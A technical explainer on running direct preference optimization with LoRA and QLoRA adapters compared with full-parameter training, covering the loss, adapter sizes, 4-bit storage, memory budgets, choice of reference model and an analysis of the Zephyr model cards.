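# Direct preference optimization with LoRA and QLoRA compared with full-parameter training

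## What are DPO, LoRA and QLoRA, and what changes when they are combined?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a large network with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and changing only a small set of added weights. QLoRA is LoRA on a model whose frozen weights take up about 4 bits of memory each instead of the usual 16.

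DPO defines the loss, the quantity that training minimises. LoRA and QLoRA determine which parameters training can change and how the rest are stored in memory, so either works with DPO. Combining them reduces the number of GPUs needed. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used 16 data-centre GPUs to run DPO on every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model, while most people who want to align a model of that size have one or two.

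### The DPO objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real pairs are longer, and the judgments are noisier. UltraFeedback, a dataset common in open recipes, has 64,000 prompts with four model-written answers each, all scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues used the top-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to make the task harder.

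DPO normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT, the model learned nothing useful from the preference data. DPO uses two copies of the SFT model. It trains one, called the policy, and keeps the other frozen as the reference model, against which it measures every change in the policy.

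The objective comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and more elaborate procedure that first trains a separate reward model to score answers. That procedure looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers that the policy itself writes, of their log-probability under the policy minus their log-probability under the reference. Beta (β) sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because a policy that chases reward alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

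This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer has a reward one unit higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of the first over the second by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

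Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

They then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both answers share a prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the preference probability depends only on the two models' log-probabilities.

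Three quantities follow from this. The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the policy minus that under the reference, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Beta times the log-ratio is the implicit reward, which training logs simply call "rewards". The margin m is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(βm)

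and its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, is

−β · σ(−βm) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, β · σ(−βm), sets the weight of the pair. It equals β/2 at zero margin, approaches β when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order by a large margin, and becomes small once the margin is a few times 1/β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate into repeated words.

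*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters the loss only implicitly, through the reference model. The loss has no term for what the policy does on answers outside the dataset.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 nats and the rejected one −110. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the weight is 0.05. Later in training, the policy gives −125 and −130. The log-ratios are now −5 and −20, so the margin is 15 nats. The implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.0, so the reward margin is 1.5. The loss has fallen to 0.201 and the weight to 0.018, just over a third of its starting value. With β = 0.01, the same two models would give a reward margin of only 0.15, a loss of 0.621 and a weight of 0.0046. That weight is still 93% of its starting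 value of 0.005, so training would keep widening the margin on this pair with nearly its initial weight.

Both answers in this example became less likely, but the loss still fell because it depends only on the difference between them. Hugging Face describes this as the typical course of DPO. The same pattern appears in the model card for its *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a QLoRA model trained on UltraFeedback. On held-out pairs, the average implicit reward is −0.86 for preferred answers and −1.53 for rejected ones, a reward margin of 0.66. Dividing the margin by β converts it to nats. The training log on an older copy of the card implies that β is 0.01, because a reward falls by 0.141 while the matching log-probability falls by 14.1 nats. The margin is therefore about 66 nats. At β = 0.1, the same reward margin would be less than 7 nats.

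### The LoRA adapter and its size

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies the vector passing through a layer. A LoRA adapter leaves such a matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and it limits the rank of the change that the adapter can express. The adapter scale is the constant α divided by r, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the learning rate. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start A at random values and B at zero, so their product is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the frozen one. After training, one can add the product into W₀ and run the result with no extra computation. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) still uses the same formula,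 including α/r.

The case for a small r is empirical. Hu and colleagues guessed that the weight change a task needs has low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, they found rank 1 competitive with rank 64 on two supervised tasks when they adapted two or more of the attention matrices. They did not test preference training, and they did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task or dataset.

An adapter on one matrix has r × (inputs + outputs) trainable parameters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this count for non-square matrices. Mistral 7B, the base model for many open DPO recipes, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and keys and values of width 1,024 (8 heads × 128) (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). With an adapter on each linear layer, the trainable parameters add up as follows.

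| Matrix | Inputs × outputs | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 × 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 × 4,096 | 18,432 |
| One layer | | 81,920 |
| All 32 layers | | 2,621,440 |

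So the adapter has about 2.62 million × r parameters, which is 42 million at r = 16 and 336 million at r = 128. The frozen matrices it adapts hold 6.98 billion weights, so these adapters have 0.6% and 4.8% as many parameters as full-parameter training would update in those matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices in most of their experiments, which here would take under 7 million parameters at r = 16. Because adapter size depends on which matrices are adapted as well as on the rank, a report that gives only the rank describes a LoRA run incompletely.

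LoRA saves memory mainly in the optimizer. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, in addition to the gradient. LoRA trains only the adapter's parameters, so only those need gradients and averages. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut training memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

### 4-bit storage in QLoRA

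After that saving, the frozen model takes up most of the remaining memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks it by rounding the weights. It splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. This format, called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), places the levels closer together near zero, where the roughly bell-shaped distribution of weights is densest. Each block needs its own scaling constant, which would add half a bit per weight, but quantizing the constants too reduces that to 0.127 bits. At 4.127 bits per weight, the 6.98 billion weights above take 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 14 at 16 bits. The 4-bit form is used only for storage. Whenever a layer runs, the software expands its weights to 16-bit numbers, multiplies, and passes gradients through to the adapter without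 updating the frozen matrix.

Rounding changes the model slightly before training begins, but Dettmers and colleagues found that training the adapter made up for it. Averaged over four sizes of the LLaMA model and two instruction datasets, QLoRA scored 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and LoRA on a 16-bit base scored 53.0%. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, they could match full fine-tuning only with adapters on all linear layers, which is probably why DPO recipes tend to adapt all of them. They chose supervised training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, even on datasets that contained human preferences, so it would take further evidence to show that QLoRA also matches 16-bit LoRA under DPO.

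### DPO with an adapter

When the methods are combined, the policy computes its log-probabilities with W₀ + (α/r)BA instead of W₀, and the DPO loss stays the same. B starts at zero, so every margin starts at zero if the reference is the same frozen model.

However, Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution above for a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning a policy that can represent any distribution over answers. No real network meets this condition, but a rank-16 adapter can change the model in far fewer ways than full-parameter training can. A LoRA run and a full-parameter run with the same data and beta share a target, but they may end at different distances from it or make equal progress towards it by different routes, so we need two measurements to tell these cases apart.

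### Alignment strength and drift

Alignment strength is how much preferred behaviour has increased. The measure that takes the least compute is held-out preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The QLoRA model above scores 74%. This measures how the model ranks answers that others wrote, so a high score doesn't show that the model writes good answers itself.

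A judged win rate measures output quality more directly. The trained model answers new prompts, and a person or a strong model compares each answer with a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries of forum posts with human-written ones, and DPO's won about 61% of the time. In one comparison, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% of the time and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time, so GPT-4 was about as good a judge as a person, though neither was very precise. Chat benchmarks also use a model as the judge. Tunstall and colleagues used MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 questions.

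Drift is how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The standard measure is sequence-level KL, computed by sampling answers from the policy and summing the divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. Rafailov and colleagues used this measure in an experiment on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, measured reward and KL every 100 steps, and plotted one against the other because a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL need not be an improvement. The same reasoning applies when comparing adapters with full-parameter training.

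Log-ratios on the dataset's own pairs are a sign of drift that is easier to obtain, since every DPO run logs them (multiplied by beta), but they need careful interpretation. In the QLoRA run above, the average log-ratio of preferred answers is about −86 nats, because their average log-probability is roughly −250 under the reference model and −336 under the trained policy. This is a large drop, but it doesn't determine the size of the KL, which averages over what the policy writes, and the policy has become less likely to write these answers.

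### What else changes in an adapter run

In a clean comparison, only the set of trainable weights would differ, but published adapter runs usually differ from full-parameter runs in at least four other ways. One is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update step and is typically about ten times higher for adapters. For full-parameter DPO, Rafailov and colleagues default to 1e-6 and Tunstall and colleagues used 5e-7. For adapters, Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5, and it used 5e-6 for its QLoRA model.

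Precision changes as well. Tunstall and colleagues trained in 16-bit arithmetic throughout, while QLoRA puts 16-bit adapters on 4-bit weights.

The starting checkpoint can also differ, which is easier to overlook. Hugging Face's QLoRA model started DPO from an SFT model trained with QLoRA. Its full-parameter counterpart started from a fully fine-tuned one, according to *Zephyr-7B-DPO-Full*, a summary on the model-hosting site Featherless. Any gap between the two models after DPO may therefore have existed before it.

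The DPO reference model depends on the checkpoint from which training starts. TRL uses the initial policy as the reference by default, and in an adapter run this can be the training model with its adapter switched off. With QLoRA, the reference model's weights are also rounded to 4 bits, so a QLoRA run and an unquantized run compute their log-ratios against different reference models.

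## How does the model with its adapter switched off serve as the reference?

Full-parameter DPO normally keeps two complete models in memory, the policy and the reference. A LoRA run can get the log-probabilities of both from one model. Training never changes the base weights W₀, so skipping the added term (α/r)BA gives back the model as it was before the adapter was added, which serves as the adapter-disabled reference.

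The *disable_adapter* function in PyTorch's torchtune training library switches the adapter off without copying any weights. It sets a "disabled" flag on each module that has an adapter, runs the caller's code, and then clears the flags.

### One training step

Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a guide to modifying TRL's trainers, includes a short loss function that shows the order of operations. Its example uses a separate reference model, but an adapter run differs only at step 2:

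1. The software puts the preferred and rejected answers, each with its prompt, into one batch and runs the model with the adapter on. It keeps what the backward pass will need.
2. It switches the adapter off and runs the same batch again without tracking gradients, so it can discard each layer's intermediate results as it goes.
3. For each of the two passes, it sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, leaving out the prompt.
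4. It computes the log-ratios, the margin and the DPO loss from these sums.
5. It switches the adapter back on for the backward pass, which carries the gradient through the frozen matrices to A and B. The optimizer then updates A and B only.

If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to one adapted matrix W, the chain rule gives

gradient for B = (α/r) · G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) · Bᵀ G

A new adapter has B = 0, so the gradient for A is zero at the first step and only B changes. Matrix A starts to change once B is nonzero.

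The reference contributes no gradient. It enters the loss as two constants per pair, so a run can also compute them in advance and store them.

### The ln 2 check

While B = 0, the model computes the same function with its adapter on or off, so every log-ratio is 0 and the loss on every pair is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. This value does not depend on beta, rank, adapter scale or dataset. If a run starts with a different loss, its policy and its reference are not the same model.

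The first loss in a training log is an imprecise value for this check because Hugging Face's TRL averages the loss over each logging interval, ten steps by default, so it already includes some training. The `eval_on_start` setting gives a cleaner number by running an evaluation before the first update. Reward accuracy at that point can be alarmingly low. TRL counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer's implicit reward is strictly higher, so a set of exact ties scores 0% rather than 50%. Tiny numerical differences can break some of the ties, which makes the accuracy before training meaningless.

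The implicit rewards can reveal mismatches between the starting policy and the reference that the loss does not. If β = 0.1 and the policy starts with both answers of every pair 30 nats more probable than under the reference, the margins are still 0 and the loss is still 0.693, but both logged rewards are 3.0 instead of 0. A mismatch that differs between the two answers does change the loss. With margins of +10 nats on half the pairs and −10 on the other half, the two losses are 0.313 and 1.313, so the average loss is 0.813 even though the average margin is zero.

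A starting loss of 0.693 shows only that the policy and the reference match. A run that never loaded its SFT weights also starts at 0.693, as does one with the preferred and rejected columns swapped.

### A memory budget for a 7B model

Mistral 7B has 7.24 billion parameters. The matrices that LoRA adapts contain 6.98 billion of them, and the input and output embeddings contain almost all the rest. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of the model takes 14.5 gigabytes.

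Full-parameter training in mixed precision typically needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The reference model adds 2 more bytes per parameter. A rank-16 adapter's 42 million parameters also need 16 bytes each, for a 32-bit weight, its gradient and the two averages, which comes to 0.7 gigabytes. The budget below is in gigabytes and leaves out activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass. For QLoRA, it assumes 4-bit linear layers and 16-bit embeddings.

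| Set-up | Model weights | Adapter, gradients and optimizer | Separate reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPO, 16-bit reference in memory | 14.5 | 101.4 | 14.5 | 130.4 |
| Full DPO, precomputed reference | 14.5 | 101.4 | 0 | 115.9 |
| LoRA, 16-bit reference in memory | 14.5 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 29.6 |
| LoRA, adapter-disabled reference | 14.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 15.2 |
| QLoRA, 16-bit reference in memory | 4.1 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
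| QLoRA, adapter-disabled reference | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.8 |

In full-parameter DPO, the reference model accounts for 11% of the total memory, and training still needs several GPUs without it. Loading a second model as the reference nearly doubles the memory needed for a LoRA run and quadruples it for a QLoRA run. Using the model with its adapter disabled as the reference therefore matters most on small hardware. In *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, alvarobartt pointed out that a LoRA tutorial notebook was loading a second model unnecessarily. Another user replied that removing it had solved a memory problem on Google Colab, a service that rents out single GPUs.

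Others in that thread got a runtime error when they passed a reference model along with an adapter. TRL later added a setting, `force_use_ref_model`, that allowed both. Hugging Face scheduled the setting's removal for version 0.29.0, and from that version on, the trainer uses any reference model it receives. An old script that passes an unnecessary second model may then run without an error and take up the extra 14.5 gigabytes.

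Loading the model in 32-bit precision can also cancel the memory saved by not keeping a separate reference model. Hugging Face does this when a user gives TRL a model's name but no data type. A LoRA run on Mistral 7B would then hold 29 gigabytes of frozen weights, as much as two 16-bit copies.

Activations take additional memory, depending on batch size and answer length. At TRL's defaults of eight pairs per GPU and at most 1,024 tokens per sequence, the policy's raw scores for Mistral's 32,000-token vocabulary alone can take about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits. The reference pass produces another array of the same size, which the software can discard after computing the summed log-probabilities.

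### Precomputing the reference

The reference never changes, so a run can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once and save them. Two 32-bit numbers for each of 64,000 pairs take about half a megabyte. The TRL setting for this is `precompute_ref_log_probs`, which alvarobartt recommended for full-parameter runs, which have no adapter to switch off. This pass can also use larger batches than training because it stores nothing for a backward pass.

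With an adapter, precomputing the reference log-probabilities saves hardly any weight memory, but it can save time. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. A LoRA step includes one forward pass for the policy and one for the reference, plus about 2N operations to carry gradients back through the frozen layers. By default, TRL also recomputes the policy's forward pass during the backward pass to save memory. This adds another 2N, so the reference pass is a quarter of the work. Over three epochs, TRL's default, precomputing replaces three reference passes with one and cuts total computation by about 17%. Over a single epoch it saves nothing, since the reference still has to process every pair once.

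TRL does not allow precomputing with streamed datasets or with the Liger kernel, an add-on that reduces memory use. The saved sums are also valid only for the exact tokenization used to compute them, so changing the chat template or the length limit afterwards means they no longer match the data.

### When SFT was itself an adapter

Switching off the adapter gives the correct reference only if the weights underneath are the SFT model. Many people who run DPO with an adapter also did SFT with one. If they load the base model with its SFT adapter and continue training that adapter, the policy starts as the SFT model, but switching the adapter off also removes the SFT changes, so the reference is the base model.

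Shamima, in *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward*, ran into this while testing whether DPO's implicit reward works as well as a separately trained reward model. The project did SFT on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a rank-16 adapter, then ran DPO on 8,000 pairs with TRL 0.15.2. Shamima warns that letting TRL disable the SFT adapter makes the raw base model the reference and "silently changes every implicit-reward number". Before running DPO, the project therefore merged the SFT adapter into the weights and trained a new adapter on the result. The case shows how the error arises, but Shamima had published no accuracy figures when uploading the models, so we can't tell from it how much the error harms the trained model.

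In the earlier example pair, the SFT model assigns log-probabilities of −120 nats to the preferred answer and −110 to the rejected one. Suppose the raw base model assigns them −160 and −135. If the base model is the reference and β = 0.1, the log-ratios before any DPO training are +40 and +25, a margin of 15 nats. The loss is then 0.201 and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.018, compared with 0.693 and 0.05 when the SFT model is correctly used as the reference. The pair therefore looks mostly learned and is logged as correctly ranked, even though the SFT model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

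The error can also go the other way. If the base model gave the two answers log-probabilities of −145 and −150, the margin would start at −15 nats and the weight would be 0.082. So the wrong reference shifts weight among pairs according to what SFT changed.

It also changes the target, because DPO's ideal solution is a reweighted version of the reference. If the reference is the raw base model, that solution no longer builds on what the model learned in SFT, such as answering in the chat format or stopping at the end of an answer. The policy still starts from the SFT weights, so a short run may keep these behaviors, but nothing in the objective preserves them.

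Mintlify's *peft integration*, a third-party copy of TRL's documentation, contains the sentence "The trainer automatically uses the frozen base model as the reference." This is right for the example on the same page, which starts from a fully trained instruction model, but a reader whose SFT model is an adapter could easily misread "base model" as the SFT model.

### Three remedies and their costs

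Hugging Face lists three ways to get the right reference when the SFT model is an adapter.

Loading two copies of the model, each with the SFT adapter, works with any version and any precision, but it loses the memory saving. For the 7B model, the second copy takes 14.5 gigabytes at 16 bits or 4.1 at 4 bits, plus the adapter.

Merging the SFT adapter into the base model and adding a new adapter for DPO restores the simple case. The new adapter starts with B = 0, and switching it off gives the SFT model without using extra memory. For ordinary LoRA this is probably the cleanest choice. It also lets the total change from the base model have a rank as high as the sum of the two adapters' ranks. If DPO instead continues training the SFT adapter, the combined change from both stages is limited to rank r.

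Merging is harder after QLoRA. SFT trained the adapter on top of Q(W₀), the base weights rounded to 4 bits, so the actual SFT model is Q(W₀) + (α/r)BA. Adding the adapter to the original 16-bit weights instead gives W₀ + (α/r)BA, which differs by the rounding error that the adapter had learned to compensate for. In its documentation for TRL 0.7.10, Hugging Face said that this shortcut reduced performance by 1–2% and led to more empty responses, but it gave no experiment to support the figure, and later versions omit it. Expanding the 4-bit weights to 16 bits before merging is better because it reproduces the SFT model almost exactly.

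The result, however, is a 16-bit model, which takes 14.5 gigabytes where QLoRA needed 4.1. Rounding it to 4 bits again can erase part of what SFT learned, because the expanded weights sit exactly on the levels of the 4-bit format. The narrowest gap between neighbouring levels is about 8% of the largest weight in a block. If SFT moved a weight by less than half of that gap, and the block's scaling constant hardly changed, the weight rounds back to its original level. The policy and reference would then share the degraded weights, so the training loss would still start at 0.693, and detecting the damage would require evaluating the re-rounded model.

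The third remedy avoids merging. The user loads the SFT adapter twice under different names, trains one copy and freezes the other. For each reference pass, the software switches to the frozen copy instead of turning adapters off. The frozen copy needs no gradients or optimizer state, so at rank 16 it adds 84 megabytes if stored at 16 bits. Both copies use the same 4-bit base weights, which makes this the natural choice for QLoRA. The loss still starts at 0.693, but because the two adapters start out equal rather than because B = 0. The DPO class in AgileRL, another training library, also uses a frozen snapshot by default and offers switching the adapter off as the alternative (*Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*).

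### What TRL does with an existing adapter

TRL's behaviour here depends on the version. In the release after 0.7.2, its developers made the trainer automatically merge an existing adapter if the user also supplied settings for a new one. People who wanted to keep training their existing adapter still had to load it twice and name the frozen copy in the `ref_adapter_name` setting. Shortly before version 0.29.0, Hugging Face's documentation called this "still the only supported way to do this", but Hugging Face also promised there that from 0.29.0 users could drop the setting and rely on the trainer.

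The change seems to have happened on schedule. In *bump trl to 0.29*, hjh0119 (2026) proposed an update to Swift, a training framework built on TRL. The proposal's machine-written summary lists `ref_adapter_name` among the options that TRL 0.29 removed. The update would keep the option in Swift so that old configurations still work.

To continue training an existing adapter, Hugging Face now tells users to load the model with that adapter and pass it to the trainer, without a reference model or settings for a new adapter. The initial policy can serve as the default reference here too only if the trainer preserves the adapter's starting values. A frozen second adapter would preserve them, but the documentation does not describe the mechanism. Users can check a particular run by looking at the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses before the first update. If both are zero, the reference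 matches the SFT policy. They will almost certainly be far from zero if the trainer is using the raw base model as the reference instead.

In versions before 0.29.0, anyone continuing to train an SFT adapter should apply one of the three remedies by hand. Precomputing the log-probabilities doesn't fix the problem, because it saves those of whichever model the trainer uses as the reference, even if it is the wrong one.

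### The precision of the reference under QLoRA

In QLoRA, the policy and the adapter-disabled reference use the same 4-bit weights, so rounding error affects both equally. The two models therefore agree at step 0, and every later log-ratio measures only what the adapter has learned.

A separate 16-bit reference would give different log-probabilities from the quantized policy even before training. Suppose rounding lowers the policy's log-probability of each token by 0.02 nats on average. A preferred answer of 300 tokens then starts with a log-ratio of −6 nats and a rejected answer of 200 tokens with −4. The margin before training is therefore −2 nats, which gives a loss of 0.798 at β = 0.1. Because the error accumulates with length, it cancels only when the two answers are about equally long, and training would push the policy slightly towards longer answers to offset the rounding.

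For ordinary training, the shared 4-bit reference is easier to interpret and needs much less memory than a separate 16-bit one. A 16-bit reference would anchor the policy to the SFT model as it was before rounding, and it is reasonable to want to repair the damage from rounding. But DPO would then be learning from its preference pairs and correcting quantization error through a single loss, and we could not separate the two effects in the logs. Log-ratios against the 4-bit reference don't measure how far the policy is from the unrounded SFT model, so comparing drift between a QLoRA run and a full-parameter run requires separately measuring both against one common reference.

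The same mismatch can occur without QLoRA. Hugging Face's customization guide shows how to save memory by loading a separate reference in 8 bits, which halves its size to about 7 gigabytes for a 7B model. If the policy is a 16-bit model, the loss will no longer start at exactly 0.693. The gap should be smaller than with 4-bit rounding, but is still worth measuring with an evaluation before training.

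### Dropout

Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training to reduce overfitting. In DPO, the forward passes through the policy and the reference would drop different values, so the log-ratios would contain noise even if the two models were identical. Hugging Face therefore disables dropout in both by default.

LoRA adapters often have their own dropout setting, which acts on the input to A. Shamima's configuration sets it to 0.05. Even if this dropout is active, it has no effect on a new adapter at the first step, because B = 0 makes the adapter's output zero. After that, it adds noise only to the policy's pass, because the reference pass skips the adapter. An SFT adapter that continues into DPO has a nonzero B from the start, so with active dropout the first training loss would differ slightly from 0.693 even with the correct reference. An initial evaluation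 avoids this because dropout is off during evaluation. Comparing the two losses can therefore show whether a deviation from 0.693 comes from dropout noise or from a wrong reference.

### References that move during training

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) note in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* that the choice of reference can limit how effective DPO can be. TR-DPO, a variant that TRL supports, addresses this by updating the reference during training. By default, it replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% of the current policy's weights and 40% of the old reference's. Shamima's DPO run lasted 500 steps, so with these defaults the reference would never have changed.

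TR-DPO cannot update an adapter-disabled reference by mixing in the policy's weights, because the reference and the policy share the same base weights W₀. Writing the mixture into W₀ would change the policy too. Hugging Face's documentation therefore rules out TR-DPO for adapter models without a standalone reference, and elsewhere says TR-DPO is not yet compatible with adapters at all. The documentation also rules out combining TR-DPO with precomputed reference log-probabilities, which would be out of date after the first reference update.

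A second adapter could in principle hold the moving reference, but only one version of the update is exact. If the reference simply becomes a copy of the current policy, the software can copy A and B into the reference adapter. A partial update is more awkward. Call the policy's matrices A and B, the old reference's A′ and B′, and the mixing weight w. The new reference should add

w · BA + (1 − w) · B′A′

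to the frozen weights, up to the adapter scale. Averaging the matrices separately gives a different result:

w² · BA + w(1 − w) · (BA′ + B′A) + (1 − w)² · B′A′

At w = 0.6, the product of the policy's adapter matrices gets a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.6, the old reference's product gets 0.16 instead of 0.4, and two cross terms appear that are in neither model. To represent the correct mixture exactly, an adapter could need a rank of 2r after one update and more after the next. With a standalone reference, the software can average complete weight matrices, but this requires the second model that the adapter was supposed to make unnecessary.

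A moving reference also changes how to interpret the logs. Replacing the reference with a full copy of the policy mid-run resets every margin to 0 and the loss to 0.693. After that, the logged rewards measure only the change since the last reference update, so they understate how far the policy has moved from the SFT model.

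## What do the Zephyr recipes show about the gap?

Hugging Face released models trained with the widely copied Zephyr recipe, some with full-parameter training and some with a QLoRA adapter. The full-parameter model has the lower loss and the wider reward margin. But the two runs differ in more than the adapter, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published chat scores that would show which model gives better answers.

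### From the paper to the handbook

Tunstall and colleagues published the recipe in October 2023 with the model Zephyr-7B-beta. According to its model card on Hugging Face, *zephyr-7b-beta*, it was then the highest-ranked 7B chat model on MT-Bench (a score of 7.34) and AlpacaEval (a win rate of 90.6%). Its MT-Bench score was higher than the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times as large and was trained with human feedback. Zephyr needed no human annotation, and each training run took two to four hours.

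Tunstall and colleagues trained all the model's weights. They had not tried LoRA, but wrote that they "expect similar results to hold with these methods". They gave no argument for this, so it is a guess, though one made by people who knew the recipe well.

Hugging Face then published its alignment handbook, a collection of recipes for both full-parameter and adapter training. It uploaded an adapter version of the DPO model in November 2023 and retrained it in January 2024. Others then applied the recipe to Google's Gemma models or repeated it on Mistral.

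The handbook's full-parameter run used different settings from the one in the paper. Tunstall and colleagues used β = 0.1, 32 pairs per update and three passes through the data, while the handbook run used β = 0.01, 128 pairs per update and a single pass. Only the peak learning rate, 5e-7, stayed the same. The original Zephyr-7B-beta is therefore a separate model from the handbook's full-parameter model. The handbook's full-parameter and QLoRA models come closest to a matched pair.

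### The two model cards

The figures below come from the model cards for *Zephyr-7B-DPO-Full* and the QLoRA model. The number of updates is calculated from the epoch and step columns in their training logs.

| | Full-parameter | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 5e-7 | 5e-6 |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 64 |
| Updates in one epoch | about 480 | about 960 |
| Evaluation loss | 0.5042 | 0.5473 |
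| Preference accuracy | 0.7539 | 0.7422 |
| Implicit reward, preferred | −1.050 | −0.861 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | −2.048 | −1.525 |
| Reward margin | 0.998 | 0.664 |

Both runs made one pass through the same version of UltraFeedback on eight GPUs, with the same random seed, optimizer settings, warm-up, learning-rate schedule, and versions of the main software libraries.

The full-parameter model does better on every measure of fit. The loss is 0.693 before training. Full-parameter training reduced it by 0.189 and QLoRA by 0.146, or 77% as much. The QLoRA model's reward margin is two-thirds of the full-parameter model's.

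The accuracy gap is much weaker evidence. Every accuracy on both cards is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that the trainer computed it from 256 pairs. If so, the full-parameter model ranked 193 pairs correctly and the QLoRA model 190. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, while the standard error of an accuracy near 75% on 256 pairs is about 2.7. A difference of three pairs can easily arise for reasons unrelated to the adapter. Within the QLoRA run, accuracy fell from 75.8% at step 600 to 74.2% at the end, more than the gap between the models, while the loss was still falling.

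### Recovering beta from a card

Neither card lists β, but two rows of a training log are enough to work it out. The log has one column for the average implicit reward and another for the average log-probability under the policy. Subtracting one row from another removes the reference's log-probability, which never changes:

β = change in reward / change in log-probability

Between steps 100 and 900 of the QLoRA run, the preferred reward fell from 0.0452 to −0.8628, a change of −0.9080, and the log-probability fell from −245.63 to −336.43, a change of −90.80. Dividing the first change by the second gives a β of 0.0100. The rejected answers give the same result, with changes of −1.5387 and −153.88. In the full-parameter log, the preferred reward changed by −0.6832 and the log-probability by −68.33 between steps 100 and 400, so β was 0.01 there too.

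This agrees with what people found in the recipe. When eengad asked in *Question* whether a Gemma model trained this way had used β = 0.1, another user linked to the handbook's settings file for full-parameter Zephyr training and said it sets β to 0.01. For the adapter version, the evidence is a forum post, *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, whose writer copied the settings from a workshop by Tunstall and Beeching. The settings include β = 0.01 and the same learning rate of 5e-6.

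With β known, the same two columns give the log-ratios and the reference's log-probabilities. All values here are averages in nats.

| | Full-parameter | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers, reference | −263 | −250 |
| Preferred answers, trained policy | −368 | −336 |
| Change | −105 | −86 |
| Rejected answers, reference | −263 | −252 |
| Rejected answers, trained policy | −468 | −404 |
| Change | −205 | −153 |
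| Margin | 100 | 66 |

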